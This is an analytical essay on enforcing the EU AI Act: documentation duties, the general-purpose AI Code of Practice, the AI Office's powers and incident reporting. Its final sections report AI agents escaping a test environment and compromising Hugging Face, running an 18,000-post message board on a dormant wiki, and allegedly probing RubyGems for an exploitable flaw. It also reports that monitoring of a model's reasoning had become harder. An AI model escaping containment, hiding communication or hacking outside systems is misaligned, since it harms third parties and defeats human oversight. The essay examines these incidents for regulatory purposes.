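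The duties can also be burdensome and still reveal little. A New York employer that pays for an audit of random scores has spent money and learned nothing about its software. The emotion-recognition team also did a great deal of work, but it found a fault that the old documentation had obscured. Total cost is therefore a poor measure of whether the paperwork is worthwhile. It would help to know how much is spent on testing and fixing products, and how much on describing them.

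A market surveillance authority could test whether compliance is only paperwork. It could take fifty CV-screening programs with complete files, send each one pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and compare the results with those in the file. It could also ask the companies how many hours they spent on testing and on writing, and what they changed as a result. If the files predicted the results and companies had fixed faults along the way, Raposo's complaint would only be about whether the improvement was worth the money. If the files predicted nothing, there would be a strong case that compliance is only paperwork. Cutting the documentation would then save money and do applicants little harm, but it wouldn't make the software fairer.

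Independent researchers would struggle to run this study alone. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a way to get data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them nothing similar. Researchers could more easily compare products launched just before and just after the rules start in December 2027. But companies with weak products have the most reason to launch early, so a difference between the two groups might have little to do with the assessments.

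## The Code of Practice for general-purpose models and its first enforcement

Unlike the Act's rules for CV screeners, its rules for general-purpose AI models already apply, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Most of the leading providers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The first months of enforcement are the best evidence so far of what happens when a regulator asks for the paperwork.

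### What signatories write down and what they decide

The European Commission offers the Code's transparency and copyright chapters to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to documenting their models, supplying the information to those entitled to it, and keeping the records accurate and secure. They document each model in a standard form that covers details such as its size, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. The AI Office can request its part of the form. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version,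 and the public has no right to either.

The copyright chapter deals more with conduct. Its single commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, is to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it. The measures under it include collecting only lawfully accessible web content and obeying the machine-readable notices publishers use to opt out of AI training. A publisher can partly check whether a provider obeys its opt-out without seeing the provider's files, because its own server logs record which known crawlers visited after it opted out.

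In the longest chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, describe a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and limit severe risks, and gives it to the AI Office.
2. For each model, it identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
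3. It tests the model for these risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. It adds safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, and protects the model from theft. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not go ahead.
6. It explains all this in a model report, which the AI Office receives by the time of release or, under certain conditions, up to 15 working days later.

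The company has the most freedom in the fourth step, where it must define "risk tiers". These are measurable levels of capability, at least one of which must be above what the model can do. A tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company sets the tiers and decides how much risk it will tolerate at each, and must justify both choices. Like Annex IV, the Code sets no pass mark, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe.

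The Code requires companies to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own results. The company is the first to judge whether either exception applies, so a lot depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on that question and on evaluators' independence, and wrote it up in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

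Other commitments concern the company's organisation and could easily turn into paperwork. Commitment 8 requires it to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could do that by adding titles to its existing organisation chart. It must also give the people in these roles staff, money, information and computing power, which is harder to fake. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment and adds a detailed checklist for dividing up the responsibilities. The checklist will help companies that want to comply, but it will also help companies that only want to appear compliant.

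The Code is clearly stricter than self-assessment under Annex VI in one respect. A signatory sends its model report to the AI Office without being asked, whereas the CV company has to provide its technical file only when an authority requests it. However, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model's release, and the public sees at most a summary.

### Signatories, refusals and legal effect

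About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Google signed all three chapters, although its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

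A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. Signing does not guarantee compliance. Article 53 gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow harmonised standards, and the Code's list of objectives states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing does help in practice, since the Commission said in 2025 that it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and that other providers could expect more requests for information.

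Some of the strongest criticism from outside the industry was about how the code was drafted. The drafting had nearly a thousand participants, but the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society had far fewer chances to influence the text. A large coalition of authors', musicians' and publishers' organisations said that the final package largely ignored the people the copyright rules were supposed to protect.

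The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, took the opposite view and called the burden on providers disproportionate. Both complaints can be true. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which is by far the longest, but rejected the much shorter one on copyright. Its choice is slight evidence of which duties companies expect to be burdensome.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of what the EU expects from frontier developers and thought it might also influence norms elsewhere. It is less clear how much the chapter changed at the companies. In work published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft's safety measures with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant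 passages from at least five companies.

Much of the chapter therefore already appeared in some company's documents before the Code was final. That makes it hard to call the demands outlandish, but a leading developer could also meet many of them by reorganising documents it already had. The Code probably requires more of companies that had promised less, and it turns promises that a company could drop at will into evidence that a regulator can use against it. However, the comparison covered a draft rather than the final text, and a passage in a company's policy doesn't establish that its staff follow it.

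### Complying while disclosing little

Martino Lena (2026) makes the most direct recent version of the paperwork charge in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argues that the Code names the stages at which a company must disclose something but mostly lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can meet the requirements while disclosing little. Even where the Code demands a justification, as it does for risk tiers, the company has room to decide how much is enough.

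Her main example comes from the system card, or published safety report, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes its abilities harder to test because a refusal could mean that the model can't do the task or that it can but won't. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task.

Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous tasks, completes 20, fails 30 and refuses 50. OpenAI's rule counts refusals as successes, so the model scores 70%. A rival that counted refusals as failures would report 20% for an identical model and might stay below its own risk tier. OpenAI chose the cautious rule and disclosed it. The example still supports Martino Lena's point about comparison, because two honest reports can give very different pictures of the same model. OpenAI also doesn't state in the system card that its scoring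 rule reflects a judgment about whether overestimating or underestimating a model's capabilities is worse.

In another, more troubling example of hers, the same system card reports that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend, as the main safeguard. More testing could show how much harder monitoring has become, but it couldn't settle how much of that loss is acceptable, and OpenAI made that decision itself.

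Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety thresholds because she thinks the technology changes too fast. She proposes that the AI Office list the points in a model's lifecycle where providers make safety judgments, and require every provider to state what it chose at each point and why. The AI Office could then see which companies' choices are unusual. This would make the documents more useful with fairly little extra work, but a company could complete every entry honestly and still release a dangerous model. The proposal would work only if someone at the AI Office challenged bad answers.

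### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office can now do that. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, the Commission's group of independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office test the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can appoint outside experts for this and request access to the model through an API, the interface software uses to query it, or access to the source code. Article 93 covers corrective measures, including restricting or withdrawing a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

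According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a new regulation on the procedure for tests and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026. It covers technical access, the choice of experts and the provider's right to respond to preliminary findings.

The European Commission still describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice of tool. That may be sensible with a small staff. Earlier in 2026, the AI Office had 140 employees, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Its staff are better placed than the national authorities that will supervise CV-screening systems, because they have only a handful of frontier companies to watch. The Office can also draw on advice from Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and are now members of the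 Scientific Panel.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their safety duties. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

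Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects of the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She didn't name the recipients, but said some providers got no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

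The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many providers published sketchy summaries or none. So a year after this duty began, some companies had not done even the paperwork. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and it can fine the company if that one also goes unanswered.

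By October the safety requests had become more pointed. The German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to the Euronews account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

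If Euronews is right, the AI Office read the documents and found them inadequate, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that compliance is only paperwork. It is much too early to tell whether any model has become safer as a result. The companies' answers are confidential, and the Commission appears not to have announced any finding of a breach, compulsory model test or fine by early December 2026. To judge the effect on safety, outsiders would need to know what a company changed after a request, and ideally to run the same containment test before and after the change.

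The investigation may also face a legal obstacle. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a closed test does not fit that phrase well. The Commission can reasonably reply, at least where the model later goes on sale, that its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and that signatories to the Code have promised to manage risk throughout that life. This argument is weaker for a model that the company never releases.

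### Three incidents and the duty to report

Under Article 55, a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for this, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 tested these rules.

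In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released. A company in a similar position could therefore argue that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

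In the second incident, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and acknowledged a need for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied, even though agents setting up their own message board on someone else's website is an obvious warning sign.

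Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported this incident to the EU. On 7 September, The Next Web wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but had not said when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without access to the reports.

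Regnier was clearer about what such reports should contain. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," he said, in a comment that The Next Web took from Reuters, and added that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. This is the right standard, because it gives the AI Office a list of planned fixes to check later. But the remark is only a spokesperson's description of how the Commission wants to read the reports.

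OpenAI sent no formal report about the third incident. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

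OpenAI may not have broken the rules, because if its account is correct, there may have been no serious incident to report. But OpenAI made the first judgment about what its own agents had done, and Euractiv suggests that the company may read the duty to report narrowly. A narrow reading is attractive to any company, because the Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm that results. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, since the same fault may kill people the next time.

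On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for faster reporting. The framework could lead to more disclosure than the law requires, but on terms that OpenAI sets. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

Clearer thresholds would help with incidents that a company knows about and would rather not report, but not with those it has missed. Outside researchers revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. The AI Office now has a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, so it can at least learn of such incidents from someone other than the provider.
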